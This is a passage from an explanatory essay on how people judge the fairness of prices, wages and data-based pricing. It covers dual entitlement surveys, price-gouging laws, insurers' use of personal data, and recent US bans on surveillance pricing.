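| Business stops growing and workers lose about 10% | Wage cut (61%) | Loss of a yearly bonus (20%) |
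| Unemployment is high and a firm cuts wages by 5% | The firm is making money (77%) | The firm is losing money (32%) |
| A popular car is scarce and costs $200 more | Dealer charges $200 above list price (71%) | Dealer ends a $200 discount (42%) |

Between 98 and 195 people answered each version, so chance alone could move a percentage by up to about ten points. The gaps within the pairs are larger, between 29 and 56 points.

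The inflation pair is the hardest to defend as a judgement about workers' welfare. A 5 percent raise during 12 percent inflation reduces what workers can buy by about 6 percent, nearly as much as a 7 percent cut when prices are stable. Kahneman and his co-authors explain the difference by saying that people see a smaller pay packet as a loss and a larger one as a gain, and mind a loss more than missing a gain of the same size. On this account, the respondents made a mistake about money. They may instead have thought that an employer who cuts a wage takes back something he had agreed to pay, whereas he never promised to keep up with inflation. Respondents were not asked for their reasons, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

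A firm can make the same terms look fairer by describing them differently. The researchers predicted that sellers would prefer to offer temporary discounts from a high list price, because customers resist the end of a discount less than a price increase. They also predicted that employers who pay part of workers' wages as a bonus would meet less resistance when they cut that bonus.

The entitlement to old terms also lapses surprisingly easily. A house painter who pays two assistants $9 an hour switches to landscaping, where the going rate is lower, and cuts their pay to $7. Sixty-three percent of respondents found this acceptable, although the employer and workers are the same as before. Many also accepted a landlord charging a new tenant a rent that they thought unfair for a tenant renewing a lease. Few objected if the landlord sold the property to someone who intended to raise the current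 tenants' rent.

### Dual entitlement

Kahneman and colleagues summarised these answers in a rule they called dual entitlement. Customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the terms of the reference transaction, and the firm is entitled to its reference profit, the profit it made on those terms. The firm may not increase its profit by imposing worse terms. But if something threatens its reference profit, it may worsen the terms by enough to protect that profit in full.

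The original question about snow shovels did not include a wholesale cost. Suppose the store buys each shovel for $10 and sells it for $15, making $5 before other expenses. The first two changes below raise the price to $20, and the third leaves it at $15.

| | Wholesale cost | Price | Profit | Customer, compared with before | Store, compared with before | Under dual entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
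| Before | $10 | $15 | $5 | | | Reference |
| A snowstorm increases demand | $10 | $20 | $10 | $5 worse off | $5 better off | Unfair |
| Wholesale cost rises by $5 | $15 | $20 | $5 | $5 worse off | No change | Fair |
| Wholesale cost falls by $5 | $5 | $15 | $10 | No change | $5 better off | Fair |

A customer who has to pay $20 for a shovel is no better off if the extra $5 went to the store's supplier rather than the store. Under the rule, fairness depends on whether the store gained by making the customer worse off, not on the customer's hardship. In one survey question, a landlord's costs had risen substantially, and raising the rent to cover them would force a tenant on a fixed income to move out. Seventy-five percent of respondents thought the increase was acceptable.

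Respondents thought a firm could fairly protect only its profit on the transaction at hand. They thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent because he had lost income from another source. But 62 percent would let a landlord charge more in one of two otherwise identical buildings because its foundation had cost more. When a grocer heard that the wholesale price of peanut butter had gone up and immediately raised the price of jars he had already bought, 79 percent called it unfair. Economists would usually value those jars at what it now costs to replace them, but the respondents went by what the grocer had paid.

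The doll question shows how the firm's gain affects judgements of fairness. A week before Christmas, a store finds one Cabbage Patch doll, a toy in great demand, and auctions it to its customers. Seventy-four percent of respondents judged this unfair. When the researchers added that the proceeds would go to UNICEF, only 21 percent judged it unfair, although the winning customer would pay just as much.

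Respondents raised these objections even when the product was not a necessity and there was no emergency. Sixty-three percent thought it unfair for a grocer to charge 25 percent extra for Red Delicious apples during a shortage, even though other varieties were plentiful. A majority also objected to a popular restaurant's $5 surcharge for Saturday reservations. Yet people who sell houses, paintings or shares for the highest price they can get attract little criticism. Kahneman and colleagues suggest this is because the buyer could resell such things at the higher price and so does not seem to have lost anything.

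### When costs fall

A simpler rule, cost-plus pricing, would explain many of these answers. Under this rule, a fair price is the seller's cost plus a customary profit, so the price should rise and fall with the cost. In the shovel example, cost-plus pricing and dual entitlement lead to the same judgements about the snowstorm and the rise in wholesale cost, but to different ones when the wholesale cost falls by $5. The store must then charge $10 under cost-plus pricing, but it can keep charging $15 under dual entitlement because the customer gets the same terms as before.

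Kahneman and colleagues tested this with a factory that sells tables for $200. In one version, the cost of making a table fell by $20 and the factory did not change its price. Fifty-three percent of respondents found this acceptable and 47 percent found it unfair. In another version, the cost fell by $40 and the factory reduced its price by $20. Seventy-nine percent found this acceptable, even though the factory kept half of the saving. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that fewer than a third of respondents said fairness required a supplier to pass on a saving in full.

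These answers count against a strict cost-plus rule, but an even split only weakly supports the claim that firms may keep everything they save. Later studies suggest that people expect firms to share the saving. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, 2020) reviews a survey by Konow in which a factory selling a table for $150 finds a supplier who charges $20 less for materials. Respondents put the new fair price at $138, which gives the customer $12 of the saving.

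They also describe a survey of 189 American business students about a department store that buys a rug for $100 and sells it for $200. When the cost rises to $120, the store raises the price to $220. The cost then falls back to $100. On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated returning to $200 at +2.3 and staying at $220 at −0.4. This result does not clearly contradict dual entitlement, because the students may have seen $200 as the normal price and $220 as a temporary departure from it. The evidence that people accept firms passing on higher costs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they accept firms keeping the savings when costs fall.

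### Later surveys

Surveys in several countries have found that people object more to price rises that follow higher demand than to those that follow higher costs. Eyster and colleagues cite a survey of 1,750 households in Switzerland and Germany, and another of 391 people in Russia and 361 in the United States. In both, people disliked price rises that increased the seller's markup. A survey of 307 Dutch people found that they accepted increases that followed higher costs and objected to those that followed higher demand. Habibi put the Russian and American questions to residents of Tehran in 1994 (*Popular Attitudes Toward Free Markets in Iran, the Former Soviet Union*), and a larger share of them called demand-driven increases unfair.

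The hardship a snowstorm causes might by itself explain the objection to the higher price of shovels. Maxwell tested this with 72 students in Florida. Eighty-six percent objected to a price increase when hardship had driven up demand, and 69 percent objected when demand had risen for ordinary reasons. Most students therefore objected even without hardship, though more did so with it.

Snir, Levy and colleagues (2024) ran a more severe test during the pandemic, reported in *Price Gouging or Market Forces?* In late 2020, they surveyed 904 people in the United States and 1,043 in Israel, using the answer scale from the Canadian surveys. They described price increases of about 30 percent on goods such as face masks, hand sanitiser and chicken, and randomly varied the reason they gave.

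| Reason for the increase | Unacceptable, United States | Unacceptable, Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Factories closed by lockdowns | 46% | 68% |
| Higher demand | 56% | 82% |
| No reason given | 57% | 82% |

The order matches what dual entitlement predicts, but the gaps are only about 11 points in the United States and 15 in Israel. In Canada, the gap between the shovel and lettuce price increases was 61 points. The wording may explain part of the difference. In the Canadian question, the grocer had paid more for his lettuce. Snir and colleagues told people that several factories had temporarily closed, without saying that the retailer's own costs had risen, and they acknowledge that some respondents may have thought the retailer was exploiting the shortage. Even so, 68 percent of the Americans who read about the closed factories objected to the price increase for toilet paper. For a good that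 people urgently need, a supply-side explanation may not be enough to make a large price increase acceptable.

People also care who receives the extra money. In *When Goliath sells to David*, Jauernig, Uhl and Pies (2024) described a hospital in desperate need during the pandemic. Half of the participants read that it hired a caregiver at 30 percent above the customary wage, and the other half read that it bought face masks from a wholesaler at 30 percent above the customary price. Both sellers benefited from higher demand. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, the average rating among the 491 participants included in the analysis was 5.41 for the caregiver's wage and 2.88 for the wholesaler's price.

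Dual entitlement does not explain this result, because it protects workers and customers from firms and does not cover a worker who profits at an institution's expense. Jauernig and colleagues explain it by perceived power. Participants thought the caregiver had less power in relation to the hospital than the wholesaler did, and those who saw the seller as weaker rated the increase as fairer. The researchers suspect that these judgements are inconsistent, since both sellers had the same bargaining advantage at the time. But a caregiver in a hospital full of infectious patients, unlike a mask wholesaler, also does more dangerous work than usual. Participants may have seen the extra pay as compensation for that risk, but the study did not measure this.

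### Comparing someone with their past and with other people

Dual entitlement protects a person's position over time, while anti-discrimination law protects it in relation to other people. A profitable employer who cuts everyone's wages by 10 percent violates dual entitlement but does not discriminate. An employer who has always paid women less discriminates, though nobody's terms have changed. Kahneman and colleagues limited their account to cases in which the fairness of the reference transaction was not in question, so they did not claim that respondents would approve of the second employer.

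The two standards conflicted at Corning Glass Works, which had long paid the men who inspected its glassware at night more than the women who inspected it by day. In 1969 the company adopted a single rate for newly hired inspectors but kept a higher rate for existing employees on the night shift. Under dual entitlement this was fair, because those workers were used to the higher wage. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that the arrangement perpetuated the earlier discrimination and was unlawful. Corning could not have complied by cutting the men's pay, because the Equal Pay Act forbids employers to equalize pay by lowering anyone's wage. The Act therefore requires equal pay for women and men and also protects the men's reference wage.

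People sometimes also judge fairness by comparing individuals. In one of the Canadian questions, a landlord learns that his tenant has taken a job very close to the house and is unlikely to move, so he raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. Ninety-one percent called this unfair, a larger share than objected to the shovel price increase or the wage cut. The rent increase is unfair under dual entitlement because the landlord's costs had not risen, but that does not explain why nearly everyone objected. "Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking" attributes the reaction to the landlord's deliberate exploitation of one person's dependence on him. That explanation involves a comparison with other tenants, who would not pay the extra $40 because they could leave. The case resembles personalised pricing, which means charging individuals different prices based on data about them.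 Anti-discrimination law would not help the tenant, since living near one's work is not a protected characteristic.

Another question involved no change. A grocery chain has the same costs everywhere but charges 5 percent more in the one town where it has no competitors. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought this unfair, and the answers were much the same when the difference was 10 or 15 percent. The natural comparison is between shoppers in that town and shoppers elsewhere. A defender of dual entitlement can say that the price in the other towns is the reference, and Kahneman and colleagues do allow market prices to serve as references. But if a reference can be either someone's own past terms or other people's present ones, the rule predicts little until we know which respondents have in mind. The authors accept that people who agree on the general rule may disagree about a case because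 they have chosen different references.

The law therefore differs from public judgement mainly in restricting the grounds for comparing people. A shopper may resent paying more than people in the next town, whatever the reason, but a court would need evidence linking the difference to a characteristic such as race. The public also objects to discrimination, as the answers about the drugstore's older workers showed.

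### How unfair terms become normal

Kahneman and colleagues give an example of how terms that people at first resent can become the reference for judging what is fair. Charging more than the list price for a popular car may begin as an unfair exception, spread slowly from dealer to dealer, and end as a norm that nobody objects to.

Herz and Taubinsky, in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, tested whether past transactions affect what people will accept. In their main experiment, 150 people, mostly students in Zurich, divided sets of 100 chips. A proposer offered a responder some of the chips and kept the rest if the responder accepted. If the responder refused, neither received anything. Each chip was worth three times as much money to the proposer as to the responder.

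For the first fifteen rounds, participants were randomly assigned to one of two markets. In one market, two proposers competed for a single responder, and their offers averaged 78 chips. In the other, two responders competed for a single proposer, and the offers averaged 31. Everyone then played fifteen more rounds in pairs, without competition, and responders stated the smallest offer they would accept. In the first of these rounds, responders from the high-offer market demanded 49 chips on average, and those from the other market demanded 36. Both groups now faced the same game, so the difference came from their earlier experience.

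Herz and Taubinsky express the result in terms of entitlement. Suppose that a responder feels entitled to a share *r* of all the money, and that each unit by which he falls short bothers him as much as losing *β* units. An offer of *x* chips gives him *x* and gives the proposer 3(100 − *x*), counted in the responder's money, so the total is 300 − 2*x*. Refusing gives him nothing. He therefore accepts if

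*x* − *β*[*r*(300 − 2*x*) − *x*] ≥ 0, which means *x* ≥ 300*βr* / (1 + *β* + 2*βr*).

If *β* is 0.67, as estimated, a responder who feels entitled to 39 percent of the money demands about 36 chips, and one who feels entitled to 61 percent demands about 49. These demands match the averages for the two groups. The same averages would appear if everyone felt entitled to half and the groups differed only in how much they minded getting less (*β* of 0.46 and 0.94). The data therefore cannot distinguish a change in what people think is fair from a change in how much they care about it.

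The effect weakened as both groups gained experience of the same game. Over all fifteen rounds the gap averaged about 10 chips, with weaker statistical support than in the first round. The paper's introduction describes the decline as about half, but its results section describes it as slight. In two further experiments, some participants switched roles and others learned about the offers in both markets. The researchers attributed between half and three-quarters of the effect to the offers people had observed and the rest to what they had earned themselves, so people can evidently get used to terms they have only seen others accept.

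Dividing chips for an hour is very different from working for years. But if wages work the same way, workers whose employers have always underpaid them may accept offers that other workers would refuse, and their acceptance would be poor evidence that the pay is just.

### Price-gouging laws

Many American states have turned part of this popular standard into law. According to Purdue Global Law School's *Price Gouging vs Market Response*, 39 states, the District of Columbia and four territories have rules against price gouging, meaning steep increases in the price of necessities, usually during an emergency. There is no general federal law. Some state laws followed directly from public anger. According to an article in the National Law Review, California passed its statute in 1994, after the consumer affairs department in Los Angeles received more than 1,400 complaints about prices following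 the Northridge earthquake. The state's consumer department at first favoured a 50 percent ceiling on increases, but the legislature chose 10 percent.

Congressional Research Service's *Gasoline Price Increases* (2026) compares the statutes. Most use an earlier price as the reference:

| State | Limit during a declared emergency |
|---|---|
| Georgia | No increase over the price immediately before, for goods and services the governor lists |
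| California | 10% above the seller's own price immediately before |
| Alabama | An increase of 25% or more over the area's average price in the previous 30 days is evidence of an unlawful price |
| Florida | A "gross disparity" from the average price in the previous 30 days is evidence of an unlawful price |

State laws generally let a seller defend a price increase by showing that its costs rose. This defence and the use of the earlier price as a reference point come close to dual entitlement, the principle that a customer can rely on the old price and the seller can protect its old profit.

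Cal OES's *Price Gouging*, a guide from the state's emergency services office, explains the California rule in detail. Suppose the governor declares an emergency after a snowstorm, and shovels count as emergency supplies. A store that paid $10 for each shovel and charged $15 may now charge up to $16.50, so the increase to $20 would be a crime. If the supplier raises the wholesale price to $15, the store may add its customary markup, here $5, and then another 10 percent, for a maximum price of $22. Someone who has never sold shovels has no earlier price to serve as a reference, and may charge at most 50 percent more than the shovels cost. Offenders risk up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $10,000.

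The statutes are narrower than the popular rule in most respects. They would not cover the Red Delicious apples or the Saturday surcharge, because most apply only to necessities during emergencies. California also permits a 10 percent price increase unrelated to costs, whereas three-quarters of the Canadian respondents objected to a grocery chain that charged 5 percent extra.

For rent, however, the California statute goes further than the popular rule. Its 10 percent limit protects prospective tenants as well as existing ones, although many people in the Canadian surveys would have let a landlord charge a newcomer more. The California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging* adds that a landlord may not accept a higher rent even when a prospective tenant offers it. Protecting prospective tenants makes sense after a disaster, when they may have just lost their homes, but the lay reference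 transaction does not protect them.

Economists have long objected to such laws. A higher price for shovels gives manufacturers a reason to make more and stores elsewhere a reason to send theirs to the snowbound town. If the law holds the price at $16.50, those extra shovels may never arrive. On this view, the respondents in Toronto and Vancouver noticed the store's gain and overlooked how the higher price would help later customers.

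Kominers and Dworczak (2025), in *A Price Theory of Price Gouging*, reply to the economists with an economic argument. They say that price gouging occurs in a competitive market when a price below the market-clearing level, where supply equals demand, would increase total welfare. This can happen because buyers have different incomes. A rich household may outbid a poor one for a generator even though the poor household needs it more, and a dollar saved on the price matters more to the poor household. But a lower price may also reduce supply and let some generators go to people with little use for them. Kominers and Dworczak find that the circumstances in which a lower price does more good than harm match those that existing laws cover.

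Their argument for price limits does not rely on fairness, so the laws could be justified even if the public supports them for a bad reason. But it does not justify dual entitlement in general. The public's objection to higher apple prices in an ordinary shortage, when shops have plenty of other apples, would need a separate defence.

Both sides assume that the laws restrain prices, which is uncertain. Dinerstein, Lucas and colleagues examined sales of 20 essential goods around natural disasters in the United States. Demand rose, stores ran out more often and some prices went up, mostly at a minority of retailers, but the laws had no visible effect on the probability of a large increase. This could be because enforcement was weak or because retailers would have kept their prices down anyway. Kahneman and colleagues cite a gasoline shortage on the West Coast in 1920, when Standard Oil of California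 rationed its customers instead of raising prices, although no law required this and none was threatened. Its internal documents showed that its officers wanted it to appear fair.

Companies have some reason to worry about this. *Estimating the distaste for price gouging with incentivized consumer reports* (Holz, Jimenez Duran and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2024) describes an experiment in which more than 75 percent of participants gave up money to report sellers who had raised the price of protective equipment, even when other people were willing to buy at that price. They acted partly out of dislike for the sellers' profits or markups, the same motive as in the doll auction. Some may also have wanted to help enforce the law, so the result does not show how many would have paid to punish a legal price increase.

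## Lawful uses of personal data that people judge unfair

Car insurers and lenders charge each customer according to what they know about that person, and anti-discrimination law restricts the use of only a few of these facts. An American lender, for example, may charge a customer more for having moved house often, but not for being black. In surveys in the United States and the Netherlands, respondents judged many of the lawful practices unfair.

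### What Americans think insurers and lenders may use

Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, reports a survey of 1,095 American adults that YouGov ran for her in February 2019. Each respondent read about a car insurer that wanted to predict who would file claims and a lender that wanted to predict who would fail to repay on time. Both companies would charge riskier customers more or turn them away. Respondents rated how fair it was for each company to use 16 kinds of data, on a five-point scale from "very unfair" to "very fair". Kiviat told them that the companies had done statistical analysis and that every item helped predict the outcome, so anyone who thought that a company may use whatever predicts well could have rated every item fair.

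| Data | Fair for a car insurer | Fair for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |
| Accident history | about 75% | not asked |
| Record of paying rent on time | not asked | about 75% |
| How hard the person brakes, accelerates and turns | 50% | not asked |
| Where or when the person drives | about 30% | not asked |

The percentages combine "somewhat fair" and "very fair". Respondents cared how the company would use personal information. A general dislike of companies having that information cannot explain the difference between the first two rows, because the insurer and the lender would learn the same thing.

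Companies often defend newer kinds of data by saying that, unlike race or sex, they record what people choose to do. Kiviat's respondents gave that argument little weight. They put web browsing, social media activity and grocery purchases at the bottom of both lists, alongside race and sex. They were divided on other items. Thirty-six percent thought it fair for a lender to consider how many addresses a person had had in five years, and 37 percent thought it unfair. For the device that records braking and turning, 20 percent chose "very fair" and 19 percent "very unfair".

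### Relatedness and moral grouping

Kiviat also asked people to explain some of their ratings in their own words. Those who approved of an item mostly said that it was related to what the company wanted to predict. A few accepted a statistical link alone, but many more wanted a reason for it. Some saw the two situations as similar, so that a person who pays the television bill late will probably pay a loan late. Others took the data as a sign of character. One respondent reasoned that people who are responsible with credit are likely to be responsible drivers.

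Those who disapproved sometimes denied that any link existed, but more often they objected that the data put morally different people in the same category. People may move because of an eviction, to take a better job, to look after a parent or on military orders, and a count of addresses does not distinguish between these reasons. Respondents raised the same objection about driving at night, which an insurer might take as a sign of drinking but which night-shift workers cannot avoid. They rarely raised it about hard braking and sharp turns, which may be why many more of them accepted the use of that information.

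Respondents often asked whether the person had been in control of what their record showed. Medical bills can ruin a credit score, a rent increase can force a tenant to move, and an ex-spouse may pay the childcare bill late. These events look like the person's own choices in the record, but some respondents thought it wrong to hold people responsible for them.

Kiviat argues that people object to judging individuals by group averages only when the group is badly drawn, since most accept that drivers with past accidents should pay more, although some of those drivers will never have another. The US Supreme Court also objected to judging individuals by group averages in the Los Angeles pension case, but it was applying a statute that protects a short list of characteristics. Kiviat's respondents raised the same objection to the use of addresses, bills and driving hours, which no such statute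 lists.

Neither of these two lay tests, relatedness and moral grouping, depends on whether a practice disadvantages a protected group, which is the starting point for a claim of indirect discrimination. Few of Kiviat's respondents mentioned harm to minorities or the poor, but she had told them nothing about who would pay more, so their silence is weak evidence that they would not care.

Both tests have weaknesses as guides to what is fair. Respondents' judgements of relatedness depend on whether a plausible story comes to mind, and a company can supply one. In an earlier study of the American debate over credit scores in car insurance, Kiviat found that statistical arguments did not fully persuade policymakers, and that insurers then described the scores as a measure of personal responsibility. That description may be accurate for some people, but it does not fit a driver whose score fell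 because of a hospital bill. The moral grouping test can require data that people like even less. To separate the night-shift nurse from the drinker, an insurer would need to know where each had been, and only about 30 percent of respondents thought it fair to collect that information.

### The Dutch insurance survey

In a survey published in October 2025, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, asked 999 members of a Dutch online panel about ways of setting insurance premiums. People with little education were under-represented, at about 18 percent of the sample against 26 percent of the population. For each practice, respondents said how far they agreed that it was fair, that it was logical, and that the policyholder could influence the premium. The scale ran from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. The full tables appear in van Bekkum (2026),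 *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, and give these averages:

| Basis for the premium | Fair | Logical | Policyholder can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving style, recorded by a device in the car | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.69 |
| Price of the car | 3.17 | 3.27 | 3.29 |
| Age | 2.76 | 2.98 | 2.35 |
| Car's maximum speed | 2.30 | 2.29 | 2.61 |
| Postcode | 2.14 | 2.26 | 2.16 |
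| Walking 10,000 steps a day (life insurance) | 2.07 | 2.06 | 2.81 |
| Sex | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.80 |
| Colour of the car | 1.62 | 1.53 | 2.22 |
| A letter in the house number | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.76 |
| An odd house number | 1.45 | 1.37 | 1.66 |

Only the driving device and the price of the car scored above neutral. (The article's text names the car's maximum speed instead of its price, but the tables contradict it.) Respondents also disliked policies open only to one group, and it made almost no difference whether the group was family doctors, lawyers or the unemployed. Dutch insurers have long sold special policies to doctors. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that terms people first resent can come to seem normal, but that does not appear to have happened here. Many respondents may never have heard of such policies.

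In a linear model, people's ratings of how logical a premium was accounted for 84 percent of the variation in their ratings of its fairness (R² = .84). Perceived influence over the premium accounted for 54 percent. These figures cannot be added together because they overlap, since people who find a premium logical also tend to think they can influence it.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the published statistics suggest that the researchers averaged each person's answers over all the practices and then compared the 999 people. If so, a general attitude to insurers could produce much of the correlation. People would rate every practice high or low depending on how much they trust insurers, without considering the logic of any particular premium.

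Comparing practices avoids that problem. Across the twelve practices for which van Bekkum's tables give all three ratings, average fairness correlates at about .98 with average logic and about .88 with average influence. Logic also matches fairness better when logic and influence rank practices differently. Respondents thought people had less influence over a premium based on their age than over one based on their car's top speed, yet they rated age as more logical and fairer. They rated the discount for walking higher on influence than either of these, though still below neutral, but considered it less fair than both. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest that some people cannot walk far and that others get exercise that a step counter misses. That would be the same complaint about moral grouping, though the survey did not ask for reasons.

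Neither comparison shows that perceived logic makes a practice seem fair. Agreeing that "I find it logical that the insurer determines the premium like this" is already close to approving of the practice, and respondents may have disliked a premium first and called it illogical afterwards. An experiment could test this by giving a random half of the participants a good explanation for a strange premium and comparing the two halves' ratings. If the explanation raised the ratings, insurers could make some practices more acceptable by explaining them, but otherwise the correlation would give them no reason to try.

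### House numbers

The questions about house numbers came from a real case. In 2015 the Dutch consumers' association, the Consumentenbond, found that drivers at numbers 11A and 11B could pay different prices for car insurance. In 2022 it still found differences within a single street, and van Bekkum's thesis reports that prices for neighbours of the same age and sex with the same car could differ by up to €200 a year.

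In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, van Bekkum explains that insurers use house numbers in pricing because a very high number may indicate a block of flats, and flats may be in areas with lower incomes or more crime. Customers see the price without this explanation.

Suppose that 100 drivers in flats cost an insurer an average of €500 a year each in claims and 100 drivers in houses cost €300. An insurer that charges everyone the same needs €400 from each driver to cover the claims, so each driver in a house pays €100 towards claims from the flats. A competitor could also win those drivers over by charging them €350. Insurers conclude that the accurate premium is the fair one. A careful driver in a flat could object that she did nothing to cause her neighbours' claims. A careful 20-year-old could make the same objection to paying more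 because other 20-year-olds crash, but respondents objected to that much less. The survey suggests that people object to the use of house numbers mainly because they cannot see what a house number has to do with driving.

Anti-discrimination law does not help her, because a house number is not a protected characteristic. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues conclude that most of the practices in their survey do not break anti-discrimination law. Insurers in the EU may choose their customers and prices unless a specific rule prevents it. The EU anti-discrimination directives that apply to insurance cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin, although many member states protect more characteristics. Most requirements in the EU's AI Act would not apply to car insurance either, because the only types of insurance they cover are life and health.

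An insurer can still break the law by using data that look neutral. Van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes (2024), in *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation*, describe a Dutch insurer that refused home insurance to people living in caravans. The country's equality body treated this as direct discrimination because of its effect on Roma. A higher premium in a district where most residents belong to one ethnic group may be indirect discrimination, unless the insurer can justify it. Van Bekkum doubts that legislators could deal with unfair uses that remain lawful by adding characteristics such as income to the protected list, because the software would use other data that divide customers in much the same way.

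### Sex in insurance

Charging by sex is the only practice in the table that EU law plainly forbids. A 2004 directive barred insurers from setting different premiums for men and women, but let governments make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Many member states did so. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exception, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice declared it invalid, mainly because it had no time limit and could have postponed equal treatment indefinitely. The ruling took effect for new policies in December 2012. Insurers in the EU can no longer offer young women cheaper car insurance than young men on the ground that young men have more accidents.

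US states differ on whether car insurers may use a customer's sex to set prices. Kiviat notes that many states allow it, although the practice is controversial. California ended it in 2019. The Los Angeles pension ruling does not resolve whether insurers may do this, because it rests on Title VII, which binds employers, not companies selling car insurance to the public.

Public opinion on insurers' use of sex varies much less than the law. Kiviat's respondents placed sex near the bottom of the list, close to race. The Dutch average for sex was 1.73, well below postcode. The same judgement therefore agrees with the law in the Netherlands and California but conflicts with it in much of the rest of the United States. Dutch respondents had lived under the ban for more than a decade and may have learned their view from it. This explanation is less convincing for the Americans, because most lived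 in states where insurers could still use sex. But they may have carried over a principle from employment law, which has banned sex discrimination since the 1960s.

The Dutch respondents minded age much less than sex, which is harder to explain, since nobody controls either and insurers can produce accident statistics for both. One possible explanation is that pricing by age treats people alike over a lifetime, because everyone who pays the higher premium at 20 can expect a lower one at 40, whereas a man pays more for as long as the insurer prices by sex. Respondents may also have found it easier to see why inexperienced or very old drivers have accidents. The researchers did not test either explanation.

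### Charging what each customer will pay

An insurance premium is supposed to reflect what the customer is likely to cost, whereas personalised pricing uses data to estimate how much each customer is willing to pay. Kiviat left personalised pricing out of her survey and expects people to be more hostile to it. Even if a person's shopping history is an excellent guide to what she will pay, that relationship would hardly make the price seem fair to her. Nearly everyone called the Canadian landlord's rent increase unfair, even though he had a logical reason to charge more, since his tenant was unlikely to move.

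Personalised pricing can still help poorer customers. A single price is too high for some people, who then buy nothing. If the seller offers them a discount, they gain and nobody else has to pay more. *Consumer Behavior under Benevolent Price Discrimination* (Erlei, Brenig and Engelbrecht, 2024) cites field experiments by Dubé and Misra in which personalised prices benefited a majority of consumers, but those willing to pay the most paid substantially more.

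Erlei and colleagues tested whether people accept such a discount in six experiments with 3,951 participants. Buyers could get an item worth 150 coins from one of two stores run by other participants. Better-off buyers had 100 coins and poorer buyers had 50. In the simplest version, one store charged everyone 100 coins, and the other charged 100 but charged some buyers only 50. Better-off buyers would pay 100 at either store, so about half would have chosen each if they had not cared about the discount. Instead, 86 percent chose the store with one price and 9 percent chose the store with the discount.

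The main version lasted four rounds, and both stores charged 100 coins in the first two. Then the store where the buyer had been shopping introduced the lower price for others, and the buyer had to pay 10 coins, worth 3 cents, to leave. Forty percent of buyers left and did not return. In a follow-up, 37 percent left when a manager had chosen the discount and 30 percent when a pricing algorithm had, which suggests that most of those who left were not punishing the manager.

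These buyers did not know who received the discount. In the third experiment, buyers learned that it went only to people who could not otherwise afford the item, and about a third still left. It made no difference whether the better-off buyers had earned their extra coins in a task or received them by luck. Asked why they left, participants mostly said the store had unfairly passed them over.

Dual entitlement cannot explain this reaction, because the better-off buyers kept their reference price of 100 coins and the store did not gain by making them worse off. They were comparing themselves with other customers, as a claimant in a discrimination case must also do, but here the comparison counted against the poorer group.

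Buyers accepted the discount most readily when they helped provide it. In the fourth experiment, some learned that the store's sales would decide whether poorer buyers got the discount in a later session. Among them, 10 to 12 percent of those at the other store paid the fee to move to the store that offered it, roughly double the share among buyers whose purchases had no such effect. Still, 23 to 32 percent paid to leave a store that introduced it. Most participants stayed where they were, which was also the cheapest option. Shops offer discounts to students and pensioners without driving away other customers, but Erlei and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions that concern for equality probably cannot explain.

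### Surveillance pricing

American critics of personalised pricing call it surveillance pricing, and several legislatures have recently acted against it. New York State began by requiring disclosure. Under a law that took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by retailers, most businesses that set prices this way must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The notice addresses secrecy, but that may not be the main objection, since Erlei's participants left even though they knew about the different prices.

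In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group, published a test of Instacart, a grocery delivery service. They had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries at the same stores at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, with differences of up to 23 percent. Instacart said it was testing prices at random and not using personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. If its account is right, this was not personalised pricing, and a law that restricts only the use of personal data would not have stopped it. But a shopper who paid more than her neighbour for the same eggs would have had much the same complaint as if the price had been based on her data.

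Several states and cities have since gone beyond disclosure:

| Place | Measure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland and Connecticut | Laws against surveillance pricing | Signed in 2026 |
| New Jersey | Ban on using personal data to set grocery prices | Signed 23 July 2026 |
| Seattle | Ban for large grocery retailers | Adopted in autumn 2026 |
| New York City | Ban for all types of retailer | Passed by the council on 12 November 2026 |
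| New York State | Ban for certain goods and services | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 and sent to the governor |

New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act covers data from websites and from sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in stores, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state has also barred stores for a year from installing new electronic shelf labels, small screens that let a store change its prices remotely, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). Governor Mikie Sherrill objected to companies secretly using personal data to charge people "more than someone else for the exact same product" (Curl, 2026, New York Sun). Her objection compares customers with one another, as Erlei's participants did, and does not depend on race, sex or any other protected characteristic.

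New York City's council passed its ban on surveillance pricing by 44 votes to 5 (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The ban had not yet taken effect in mid-November. The city will be able to fine a business up to $1,000 for each violation. Each affected customer or transaction counts as a separate violation (Berthiaume, 2026, *New York City bans surveillance pricing*). The bill allows "legitimate and transparent" discounts, including loyalty programmes and lower prices for students and veterans.

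That exemption is hard to justify by arithmetic alone, since a cinema that charges students $10 and everyone else $15 is charging non-students more because of a fact about them. But customers can see who qualifies for an open discount and why, and people tend to resent missing a discount less than paying a surcharge. The exemption also leaves some room for discounts that help poorer customers, provided that the store advertises them. A seller that quietly estimated each shopper's income and lowered the price for those who could not afford the full amount would probably fall under the ban, even though those shoppers would gain.

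Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign the New York State bill. Business groups have asked her to veto it, and on 19 November the attorney general's office was arguing against them, according to Clark's *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (2026).

### Buying what one calls unfair

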